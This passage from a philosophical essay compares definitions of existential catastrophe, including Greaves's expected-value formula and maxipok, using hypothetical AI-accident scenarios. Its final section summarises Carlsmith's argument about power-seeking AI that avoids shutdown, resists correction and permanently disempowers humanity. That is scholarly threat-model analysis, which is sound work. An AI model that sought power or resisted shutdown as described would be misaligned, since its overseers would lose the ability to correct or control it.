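The world that recovers in the 10 per cent case might have a disappointing future. But an accident destroys potential only if it removes something that was possible beforehand, so it has not done so if the future would have been just as disappointing without it. Greaves argues that potential amounts to expected value, which would mean measuring it by an average over the possible futures instead of by the best achievable one.

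### How long is permanent

A decade of worldwide tyranny is endurable under the 2002 definition. In the 2013 paper, "permanent" means for the rest of humanity's existence. Bostrom notes that a recurrent collapse goes on for a very long time and then ends in extinction, without humanity ever having reached technological maturity. A shorter interruption is a delay, and he calls even several million years "brief" compared with the time in which humanity could use the resources of the universe.

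If the regime in the dictatorship case wasted nearly everything but fell after a million years, and humanity then flourished, no existential catastrophe would have happened under the 2013 definition. Ord gives the age of our species as about 200,000 years, so the dictatorship would have lasted about five times as long as humanity has existed, or some forty thousand generations. A reader who took "permanent" to mean longer than anyone could plan for, say a thousand years, would call the same regime an existential catastrophe.

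One passage in the 2002 paper implies a far shorter limit. Bostrom considers the view that a desirable posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive today would have died by then. The 10 per cent case could then count as existential if the damage delayed life-extending technology by a few decades. Bostrom does not endorse the view and leaves the underlying question of value unresolved.

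Permanence is also a matter of probability, since Ord counts a collapse as existential even if "some remote chance of recovery" remains. His later paper *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* refers to "irrevocably destroying" humanity's potential, which makes the permanence requirement explicit but does not specify how remote the chance of recovery must be.

A small chance of change adds up over a long period. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in any given century, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. Its chance of lasting a hundred thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Such a regime would therefore almost certainly fall within a period that the 2013 paper treats as brief, even if it seemed immovable to everyone living under it.

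Bostrom similarly argues that the longer a plateau or a pattern of repeated collapse lasts, the more likely it is that something ends it, although extinction may follow instead of progress. To be permanent in his sense, a regime would need some way to keep its chance of falling close to zero. He suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might do this.

### A rebuilt world with worse values

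Survivors might recover all of today's technology but not today's moral standards. For example, the collapse case could end after four centuries in a new industrial civilization that practises slavery and has no tradition of individual rights. Many people would hesitate to say that humanity had recovered.

A rebuilt industrial society with slavery is not yet a "flawed realization" under Bostrom's 2013 definition, which requires technological maturity and a flaw that cannot feasibly be put right. An industrial society has not reached technological maturity, and slavery could end there, as it has legally ended in our world. Bostrom similarly says that a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed".

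The rebuilt world would become a flawed realization if its people kept their values until they reached technological maturity and then made those values impossible to change, for example by building them into the machines that governed everyone. That could happen many centuries after the accident. The accident would be a cause of the catastrophe, but people born long afterwards would have made most of the decisions that led to it.

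The 2013 and 2020 definitions may lead to different conclusions if the bad values persist but could still be changed. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. A rebuilt world that could have reformed at any time but never did would belong in the second group. Under the 2013 definition, a mature civilization that fails to use its technology well is an "unconsummated realization", but only if nobody could feasibly correct the flaw. Observers might struggle to tell whether a society that never reforms could have done so.

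Counting a change in values as a loss also requires a judgment that the new values are worse. A rebuilt civilization could be crueller than ours in some ways and better in others, such as how it treats animals. Bostrom acknowledges that our present understanding of value may be confused, and he regards permanently choosing the wrong future as an existential risk even if everyone agrees on the choice. He is also willing to call an outcome an existential risk if people reasonably think it might be existentially bad, even if it would in fact be harmless.

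### The charge of technology-centred values

Cremer and Kemp, whose paper first appeared in December 2021, object to the moral assumptions behind all three definitions. They call the tradition that produced the definitions the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living beyond those of present humans is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run.

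Their clearest example, which resembles the stagnation case, is a future in which humanity lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. The 2013 definition would put that future in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think many people would find this counterintuitive, and they describe the approach as a fringe position.

Cremer and Kemp offer weak survey evidence for this. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90 per cent of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association were men. Neither result shows what the public thinks about technological stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They grant that an unrepresentative view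 may be correct, but think it is dangerous to rely on a single such view when moral questions are unsettled.

Cremer and Kemp are not satisfied with Ord's more abstract wording either. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. They reply that people must already have some idea of that potential to know which risks threaten it. Measures against risk also force choices between values, since some people would accept slower technological progress or more surveillance in return for safety and others would not. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because readers can see its transhumanist values and reject them.

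Other critics object to how the definitions treat the dead. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom calls the worst disasters in history, including the world wars and the Black Death, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none of them significantly changed the total amount of human happiness or suffering, or the long-term fate of the species. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, whose title echoes that phrase, Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that under the 2002 grid, genocide is by definition not an existential risk, because it destroys only one part of humanity.

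These critics are right that the grid ranks disasters as well as sorting them. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that an existential risk is more serious than any other risk of the same probability. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The 10 per cent case has an OK outcome by this standard, although 830 million people die.

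He suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than the direct benefit of saving a billion lives. On his lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk by one in ten million is worth as much as saving a billion lives. That estimate leaves out space settlement, and his larger estimates make the ranking far more extreme. The ranking assumes that people who may never exist count fully, which one reader commenting on Convergence Analysis' article dismisses as the "valuation of imaginary lives".

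### Replies in defence of the definitions

Defenders can answer that "potential" need not mean technology or total happiness. Ord deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, he says that almost all human achievement should lie in the future, whether one measures it by well-being, knowledge, art or the justice of societies. To care about losing that future, a person needs to believe that it could contain much more of what matters than the present does, and that we have some duty to protect it. Neither belief requires accepting transhumanism or total utilitarianism.

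This reply works well for extinction, which would end well-being, knowledge, art and justice together. It works less well for stagnation, because people who care most about science would lose nearly everything, while people who care most about justice might lose little if the survivors built a fair society. If "potential" is neutral between these people, the definition provides no single answer to whether stagnation is an existential catastrophe. The 2013 definition does provide one, but only because it includes technological maturity. Bostrom defends that choice by arguing that mature technology could produce enormous value, including vast numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

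The dictatorship case is easier to agree on. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that researchers begin with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and a permanent, oppressive world government is an obvious candidate.

Bostrom also argues that non-utilitarians can have reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for a better society, the pursuit of knowledge and the continuation of cultural traditions. He also cites a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us and people's strong existing preferences about the future. Cremer and Kemp respond that such reasons explain why people with different moral theories should care about human extinction, but not why they should put the very long run first.

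He also argues that if we do not yet know what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out and to act on the answer, which an existential catastrophe would destroy. Even someone with no fixed view of the good therefore has a reason to fear the stagnation and dictatorship cases, since both would permanently close off options. Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody wants to keep every option open. Some options are dystopias, and excluding them already requires some judgements about value.

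On the deaths, defenders can point out that disasters like the 10 per cent case have a separate name, global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp describe Ord as holding a more moderate version of the view, in which spending some resources on such disasters is justified because they can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom likewise says that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit.

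Having a second term will not satisfy someone who thinks that 830 million deaths matter enough in themselves, because it does not settle which kind of disaster deserves more effort. Maxipok gives priority to the existential kind, but that priority comes from adding up future lives and multiplying by small probabilities, and the definition includes neither step. Bostrom acknowledges that this kind of reasoning has unresolved problems with very small probabilities. A person can accept his classification of the 10 per cent case, reject the multiplication, and put preventing those deaths ahead of a one-in-ten-million reduction in the risk of extinction.

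## Definitions that count loss of expected value

A definition that requires permanent loss is hard to apply to a tyranny that will probably last forever but might fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid the others. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss was never permanent. They conclude that humanity's potential is a matter of degree, and propose to count any event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys much of the future's expected value.

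Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units without the regime and nothing under it, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the regime later falls. If the rulers then remove the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the value that was left. This holds only if a future under the regime is almost worthless. If it were worth 2 units, the takeover would leave an expected value of 2.98, and removing the chance of escape would reduce that to 2, a loss of only about a third.

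### Greaves's formula

Greaves gives the idea a precise form. Let V be the value of the future and E[V] its expected value on present evidence. Let C be the event in question, and let X be the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X happens])

The left side is the expected value that the event would destroy, and the bracket on the right is what immediate extinction would destroy. The fraction α sets how large a loss must be to count. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

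Measuring the loss against extinction leaves out any value that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also avoids the need to define an absolute zero of value. But the comparison works only if extinction would be a loss. For someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, the loss from extinction is negative, so even an event that changes nothing would meet the definition, because its loss of zero is greater than the negative threshold. Greaves accepts that such a person would need a different benchmark.

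### Judging by outcome or by prospects

One can judge an event by how things turn out (ex post) or by what it was reasonable to expect at the time (ex ante). Judged ex post, the accident in the collapse case is an existential catastrophe if nobody ever rebuilds, and observers might have to wait many centuries to find out. They could still call it an existential risk in the meantime, because risk depends on probability on either approach. Judged ex ante, the accident either is or isn't an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, and later events don't change the answer.

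Greaves thinks judging by outcome is reasonable, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who is later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Judged by outcome, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. A definition could avoid this by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, such as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami. But that would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the future. A definition could instead ignore losses that come about in ways nobody could have predicted, but that is close to judging by prospects.

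The dictatorship case raises the problem more realistically. The accident kills few people, and the decision to keep emergency powers comes later. Suppose that, on the evidence available on the day of the accident, it had a 2 per cent chance of leading to permanent world dictatorship. The accident then destroyed at most about 2 per cent of expected value, so a definition based on prospects places the existential catastrophe later, when the new authority secured its hold. A definition based on outcomes also counts the accident as an existential catastrophe.

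The stagnation case may divide in the same way. If the survivors stagnate because they ban advanced technology, an observer on the day of the accident might be unable to tell this case from the 10 per cent case, and would then have to assign both accidents the same expected loss. The later ban would destroy most of the value once it became very unlikely that anyone would lift it.

### What "potential" amounts to

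Greaves argues that "potential", in definitions like Bostrom's and Ord's, should mean expected value. The obvious alternative is the value of the best future still possible. One problem is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

Greaves's more practical objection to defining potential as the best possible future uses a case called "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1 per cent that people overthrow it. The best possible future is about as good as it was before the takeover, because humanity might escape and flourish. The definition therefore implies that the takeover destroyed hardly any of humanity's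 potential, which Greaves thinks cannot be right.

A defender could reply that only realistic possibilities count. Greaves answers that whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, and that once probabilities matter, it is natural to weight the value of every future by its probability, which gives expected value.

Ord has also considered measuring potential by the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this because many of the outcomes that worry people are catastrophes because humanity would not follow that course. For example, if everyone under a world dictatorship, including the dictators, acted as well as possible, the regime would presumably reform or step down, so by this measure the takeover would have reduced humanity's potential very little.

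She claims that the two kinds of definition are equivalent when people understand "potential" correctly, so some existing definitions may give different answers from hers. Bostrom's 2013 scheme classes even a contented farming society as permanent stagnation. Under an expected-value definition, the classification also depends on how good its members' lives are compared with the future people had reason to expect.

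Cremer and Kemp describe definitions based on expected value as more abstract but very similar versions of Bostrom's. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about, so their wording does not itself favour advanced technology. A preference for technology can still enter when somebody assigns numbers to the possible futures.

### When a discovery looks like a catastrophe

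The formula requires an estimate of expected value if the event happens, and Greaves compares two ways to make one in a case called "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and people reasonably hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. Everyone else puts the chance of permanence at 10 per cent, until somebody finds proof. *Conditioning* means updating on the discovery as one would on any other news. Permanence becomes almost certain and expected value falls sharply, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. *Counterfactual imaging* means estimating what the discovery would bring about. Finding proof doesn't make a regime permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10 per cent, and in most of the imagined worlds where people find such proof, it is misleading. Greaves prefers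 imaging because the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and the discovery only revealed it.

The choice between conditioning and imaging matters for AI accidents because a large accident is evidence of how dangerous AI is. If an AI agent killed 830 million people, everyone would learn that such agents were more dangerous than they had thought, and might reasonably expect a worse future for that reason. Conditioning counts this lower expectation as part of the loss, while imaging counts only the harm that the accident causes, since the agents were just as dangerous before it.

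Greaves uses evidential probabilities, meaning how likely each outcome is given everything the evaluator knows. Two people with different evidence can therefore disagree about the same event without either being mistaken. The approach also has trouble with past events. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since, someone evaluating the takeover in 2023 would find no loss, because their probabilities already account for it. She suggests evaluating such an event using the evidence available before it happened.

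Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind instead. Greaves develops a version based on the chances that appear in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world. President Kennedy used chance in this sense when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. This version also places the catastrophe in the secret lock-in case at the time of the takeover. Greaves is inclined to reject it because it is unclear whether the relevant chances should come from psychology, social science or some other level of description.

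### The four cases in numbers

The expected value lost in a disaster with survivors depends on the chance that humanity recovers, r, and the expected value of a recovered future, k. Value is measured on a scale where the future's expected value is 1 before the disaster and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If a future without recovery is also worth nothing, the disaster leaves an expected value of rk, and the loss is 1 − rk. k could be below 1 because the rebuilt world has worse institutions or a higher risk of later ruin.

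The stagnation and dictatorship cases are permanent by assumption, so r is 0. Their loss is 1 − u, where u is the value of the future without recovery. In these cases, the event includes the lasting ban or dictatorship as well as the accident. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | Assumed values | Loss | If α is 50 per cent | If α is 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
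| 10 per cent case | r = 0.99, k = 0.98 | 3 per cent | Not existential | Not existential |
| Collapse case, recovery more likely than not | r = 0.6, k = 0.9 | 46 per cent | Not existential | Not existential |
| Collapse case, even chance of recovery | r = 0.5, k = 0.9 | 55 per cent | Existential | Not existential |
| Collapse case, recovery unlikely | r = 0.1, k = 0.9 | 91 per cent | Existential | Existential |
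| Stagnation case | r = 0, u = 0.05 | 95 per cent | Existential | Existential |
| Dictatorship case | r = 0, u = 0.3 | 70 per cent | Existential | Not existential |

The 10 per cent case is far below either threshold. In the collapse case, with k at 0.9, the accident is existential at the 50 per cent threshold if the chance of recovery is below about 56 per cent, and at the 90 per cent threshold if the chance is below about 11 per cent. Two people who agree about the death toll, the definition and the value of every possible future could still classify the accident differently at the 50 per cent threshold if one puts the chance of recovery at 60 per cent and the other at 50.

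The value of u in the stagnation case depends mostly on moral theory. If the value of a future is proportional to the amount of life in it, and humanity had even a 1 per cent chance of settling space on the scale that Bostrom estimates, then an Earth-bound future is worth about one part in 10¹⁴ of what humanity could have expected, and the loss is almost total. Somebody who thinks that a billion years of contented life on Earth achieves most of what matters might set u at 0.7, and the stagnation case would then not be existential at either threshold.

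### Existential eucatastrophes

If survivors have an even chance of rebuilding and k is 0.9, the expected value of the future after the collapse is 0.45. If they do rebuild, it doubles to 0.9. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Their historical examples are the origin of life and, if these were not inevitable, the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence. Greaves adds the Industrial Revolution as a plausible past example and the settlement of space as a possible future one.

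Greaves can use this idea to describe an unlikely escape from an AI takeover. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the overthrow of the AI was an existential eucatastrophe. People were right to fear the takeover, even though it did much less harm than they had reason to expect.

Preventing a catastrophe and promoting a eucatastrophe can be the same project. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if a good outcome were reached and 10 if it were not, and the chance of success is 40 per cent. The expected value of the future is then 46. Success would more than double that figure, and failure would destroy 78 per cent of it. If the chance of success were already 95 per cent, failure would still be a catastrophe, because it would destroy about 90 per cent of expected value, but success would be little better than the status quo, adding only about 5 per cent.

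### When a disaster raises expected value

Survivors of an AI disaster might become more careful. Suppose that before the disaster humanity has a 40 per cent chance of later ruin, which would leave nothing of value, and that its future is otherwise worth W. The expected value is 0.6W. After the 10 per cent case, frightened governments control dangerous technology much more strictly, and the chance of later ruin falls to 25 per cent. A recovered future is then worth 0.75W in expectation, so k is 0.75 ÷ 0.6, or 1.25. With r at 0.99, expected value rises by about 24 per cent despite the 830 million deaths.

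The deaths barely change expected value. Bostrom estimates at least 10¹⁶ future lives for Earth alone, and 830 million is about one twelve-millionth of that. Even the collapse case, in which 7.5 billion people die, would raise expected value if k were 1.25 and the chance of recovery were above 80 per cent. If the 10 per cent case cut the risk of ruin from 60 to 20 per cent, it would nearly double expected value. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that raises expected value by an amount comparable to the existing expected value, so the accident would qualify.

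One reply is that the numbers are too optimistic. A disaster could just as well leave countries poorer, more suspicious of each other and less able to control anything. If it raised the chance of later ruin from 40 to 55 per cent, k would be 0.75. Bostrom says that saving a billion lives could raise or lower existential risk, and the same must be true of losing them. The awkward result is therefore less likely, but a definition should give sensible answers in unlikely cases too.

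Another reply is to compare the accident with a better alternative. Governments could adopt the same precautions without a disaster, and the future would then be worth 0.75W without the 830 million deaths or the damage, so the accident is a loss by comparison. This is a good reason not to welcome a disaster for the lesson it might teach. It doesn't change how the formula classifies the accident, because the formula starts from what people actually expect, and they may not expect governments to adopt the precautions without a disaster.

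A defender could also count the accident as a disaster and the reforms as a separate gain. That works if the reforms were a surprise, but not if anyone could have foreseen them on the day of the accident, because the accident's expected value would then already include them.

If expected value includes everything that matters, a rise in it means that the world's prospects improved overall, even counting the deaths. The result would then matter even though the accident is still a global catastrophe. Someone who accepts the calculation and still thinks it would be wrong to cause or permit the accident needs a separate moral principle, such as a rule against sacrificing some people to benefit others.

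The remaining option is to change the values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow "value" to mean whatever we care about, so an evaluator can give people alive now much more weight than people who may never exist. To cancel the 24 per cent gain, the deaths would have to count for about a quarter of the value of humanity's whole expected future. Many people may accept that, particularly if they doubt that never being born harms anyone.

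### Adding a permanence condition

Greaves's preferred definition requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. She explains the word "permanent" with a deliberately unrealistic case. In this century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives are nothing but torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as great as from extinction. Greaves thinks it may be useful to exclude such cases, because the disasters people worry about lower expected welfare throughout the future.

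In one sense, all lost value is lost for ever. Greaves therefore distinguishes a stricter test, which a disaster passes if, at every later time, a large fraction of the value from then onwards is missing. The sadist's disaster fails this test after 2200. The collapse case can pass it if the test uses people's expectations on the day of the accident. With an even chance of recovery, they would expect every later period to be much worse than it would otherwise have been. The accident would then be an existential catastrophe even if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

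A permanence condition would exclude the 10 per cent case even if someone valued 830 million lives so highly that their loss crossed the threshold in the formula. That loss, like the sadist's, falls almost entirely within a short period, and the future afterwards is nearly as good as before.

Requiring permanence can also exclude too much. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that Bostrom's "permanent" leaves out a civilization that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Suppose humanity could have flourished on Earth for a billion years and a disaster wastes the first 600 million. If each year is equally valuable, 60 per cent of the value is lost. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the disaster is an existential catastrophe under the formula alone, but not under a strict permanence condition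 if people knew from the start that civilization would recover.

### Futures that differ by degree

If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss of 50 per cent of expected value, a loss of 55 per cent counts as one and a loss of 46 per cent does not, though the two are almost equally bad. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that decisions about the long-term future should not depend on any such threshold. They are criticising maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe.

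They describe a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. In expectation, the future is worth 99 per cent of its full value without the government and 95 per cent with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is not an existential catastrophe.

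MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of an existential catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe happens. For the world government, the existential impact is a gain of 1 point and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. In the 10 per cent case, if k is 0.98 because the recovered world is slightly worse, and not because it faces more risk of ruin, then about 2 points of the 3-point loss are trajectory impact, which someone following maxipok would ignore.

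The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and nothing we did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it:

- Any reasonably good civilization might gradually become close to the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator, for example, might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care.
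- There might be a low ceiling on value, so that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it. They reply that there is no similar floor under how bad things can get, so bad futures would still differ greatly.
- The best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that a future without them is almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this.

Even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some might use their part well. The total value would then depend on how much of space those groups controlled. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that someone unsure whether the values of possible futures fall into two clusters should usually expect a spread of values, because averaging a divided distribution with a continuous one gives some probability to the values in between.

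Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that groups which settle different star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely. They think some lock-in of values, institutions or resources this century is at least as likely as extinction. They therefore recommend attention to "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. The 3 per cent loss in the 10 per cent case is thirty times that threshold. MacAskill's 2025 essay series also has sections on preventing catastrophes short of extinction, AI rights and space governance.

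Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, not a principle of absolute validity, and intended it to help people set priorities because altruism is scarce. One reader makes this point in the EA Forum comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, and argues that a rule of thumb should be tested by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The same reader suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best outcomes leave a future less than 10 per cent as good. Most harmful lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes at either of Greaves's thresholds. Another commenter says that rival countries could agree on maxipok more easily, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

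Even a strong form of Dichotomy would not give the collapse case a clear label under an expected-value definition. Suppose the survivors either recover completely or lose everything. The expected loss would then equal the chance that they lose everything, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Anyone who believes in Dichotomy could judge by outcome instead, and say the accident has, for example, a 40 per cent chance of proving to be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi would want to know the size of the expected loss. Either figure would give a decision-maker more information than a yes or no.

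## How an accident could become a permanent loss

Anyone who gives an accident a 40 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe needs to explain how the loss would become permanent. A power-seeking agent would resist recovery, but after an accident caused by recklessness, something else would have to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

### From damage to disempowerment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a six-premise argument about the period up to 2070. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true.

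1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
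4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

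The last three premises separate great damage from permanent loss of control, and loss of control from existential catastrophe. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is a thousand times the property threshold in the Californian and New York laws, but someone could accept that premise and still expect people to regain control of the systems. Someone who thought that AI systems would make good use of the world could accept premise 5 and reject premise 6. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control of, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

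The 10 per cent case would cause far more than $1 trillion of damage but would not satisfy premise 4, because the agent does not seek power. Carlsmith's estimate therefore leaves out disasters that reckless agents cause on their own. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the same argument by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also concentrates on systems that acquire resources, avoid shutdown and resist correction, and sets aside human error and misuse. It uses "catastrophic" both for globally devastating harm and for threats to humanity's existence, autonomy or potential, and reports Carlsmith's figure as the chance of "an AI catastrophe". A reader could mistake this for the chance of a disaster like the 10 per cent case.

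Carlsmith explains why power-seeking matters by comparing it with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to stop it. He accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may also do a lot of harm. But they could do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they would not try to keep that power when people intervened. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the harm before it reached an existential scale.

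This is a good reason to expect recovery from most reckless accidents, but it is weaker if operators have already given an agent a great deal of power, such as control of an electricity grid or weapons. It also assumes there is time to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single action could start failures that continue without further AI involvement, and that switching off the source would not reverse what had already happened. If a reckless agent released a pathogen, for example, the pathogen would keep spreading after the agent was switched off.

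### The chance that a catastrophe proves permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it leads to a permanent loss. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI. Let E be any of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or the loss of people's meaningful influence over their future. Then

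P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C)

P(E | C) is the chance of a permanent outcome given the catastrophe. The last term covers permanent outcomes without one. These could happen, for example, if people gradually handed decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take back control.

Suppose two people think there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. One thinks 1 per cent of such catastrophes would lead to permanent loss, and the other thinks 20 per cent would. Their estimates of existential risk from this source are 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent, a twentyfold difference. If both also see a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe, their totals are 1.1 per cent and 3 per cent, less than a threefold difference.

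An extinction-only definition can hide this disagreement. Suppose the first person thinks every permanent outcome would be extinction, while the second thinks 1 per cent of catastrophes would end in extinction and 19 per cent in other permanent losses. Both would report a risk of 0.1 per cent and appear to agree.

The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it cannot show which person is right. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates. They warn against adding or multiplying separate figures for the three outcomes, because the outcomes may overlap and share causes. If a catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance of ending in extinction, a 5 per cent chance of irreversible collapse and a 5 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment, the chance of at least one could be from 5 to 12 per cent.

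They also note that the chance that a catastrophe is permanent can rise while the total risk of permanent loss falls. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures include a catastrophe, and that 10 of those 100 end in permanent loss. A new safeguard prevents 48 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones. Of the 50 catastrophes that remain, 8 are permanent, so the chance that a catastrophe is permanent has risen from 10 to 16 per cent. The total risk of permanent loss has fallen from 1 to 0.8 per cent.

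### Killing everyone

A process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill every survivor. Sienicki and Sienicki's reasons are that people are spread across the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. For instance, if 1,000 isolated communities each had an independent 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be about 0.004 per cent. A single cause that reached them all, such as a poisoned atmosphere, would remove most of this protection.

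A power-seeking agent might look for a way to kill everyone. Carlsmith includes extinction among the ways an AI system could disempower humanity, and says this could happen without hatred if humans threatened the system's objectives or competed with it for resources. A reckless agent has no reason to pursue the last survivors, but it could still kill them by destroying something everyone needs. Carlsmith mentions that AI systems could attack food, water, air, energy and a habitable climate deliberately or damage them through indifference. For the damage to kill everyone, it would have to continue after the agent stopped, or the agent would have to run until nobody was left to stop it.

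### Collapse without recovery

Far more people could die after the agent stopped than while it was running. Communications depend on electricity, and the deliveries and emergency services that keep people fed and treated depend on communications. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how one failure can prolong another, as when a breakdown in communications delays its own repair. A society may keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organize them. Backup systems that look separate may fail together because they use the same network or supplier. Failures like these could turn the 10 per cent case into the collapse case.

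Dependence on AI could make this worse. If AI systems ran the farms, power stations and hospitals, people might have to keep them running even while they caused harm. After a shutdown, too few people might remember how to do the work.

These mechanisms explain how a disaster could spread, but not why it would last. The network models that Sienicki and Sienicki cite show failures cascading through connected systems under specified conditions, but not that survivors could never build simpler systems. The history of earlier collapses is more relevant to that question. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither a failure to recover by a certain date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that a loss is permanent, so they judge by whether recovery ever happens.

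### Lock-in through the human response

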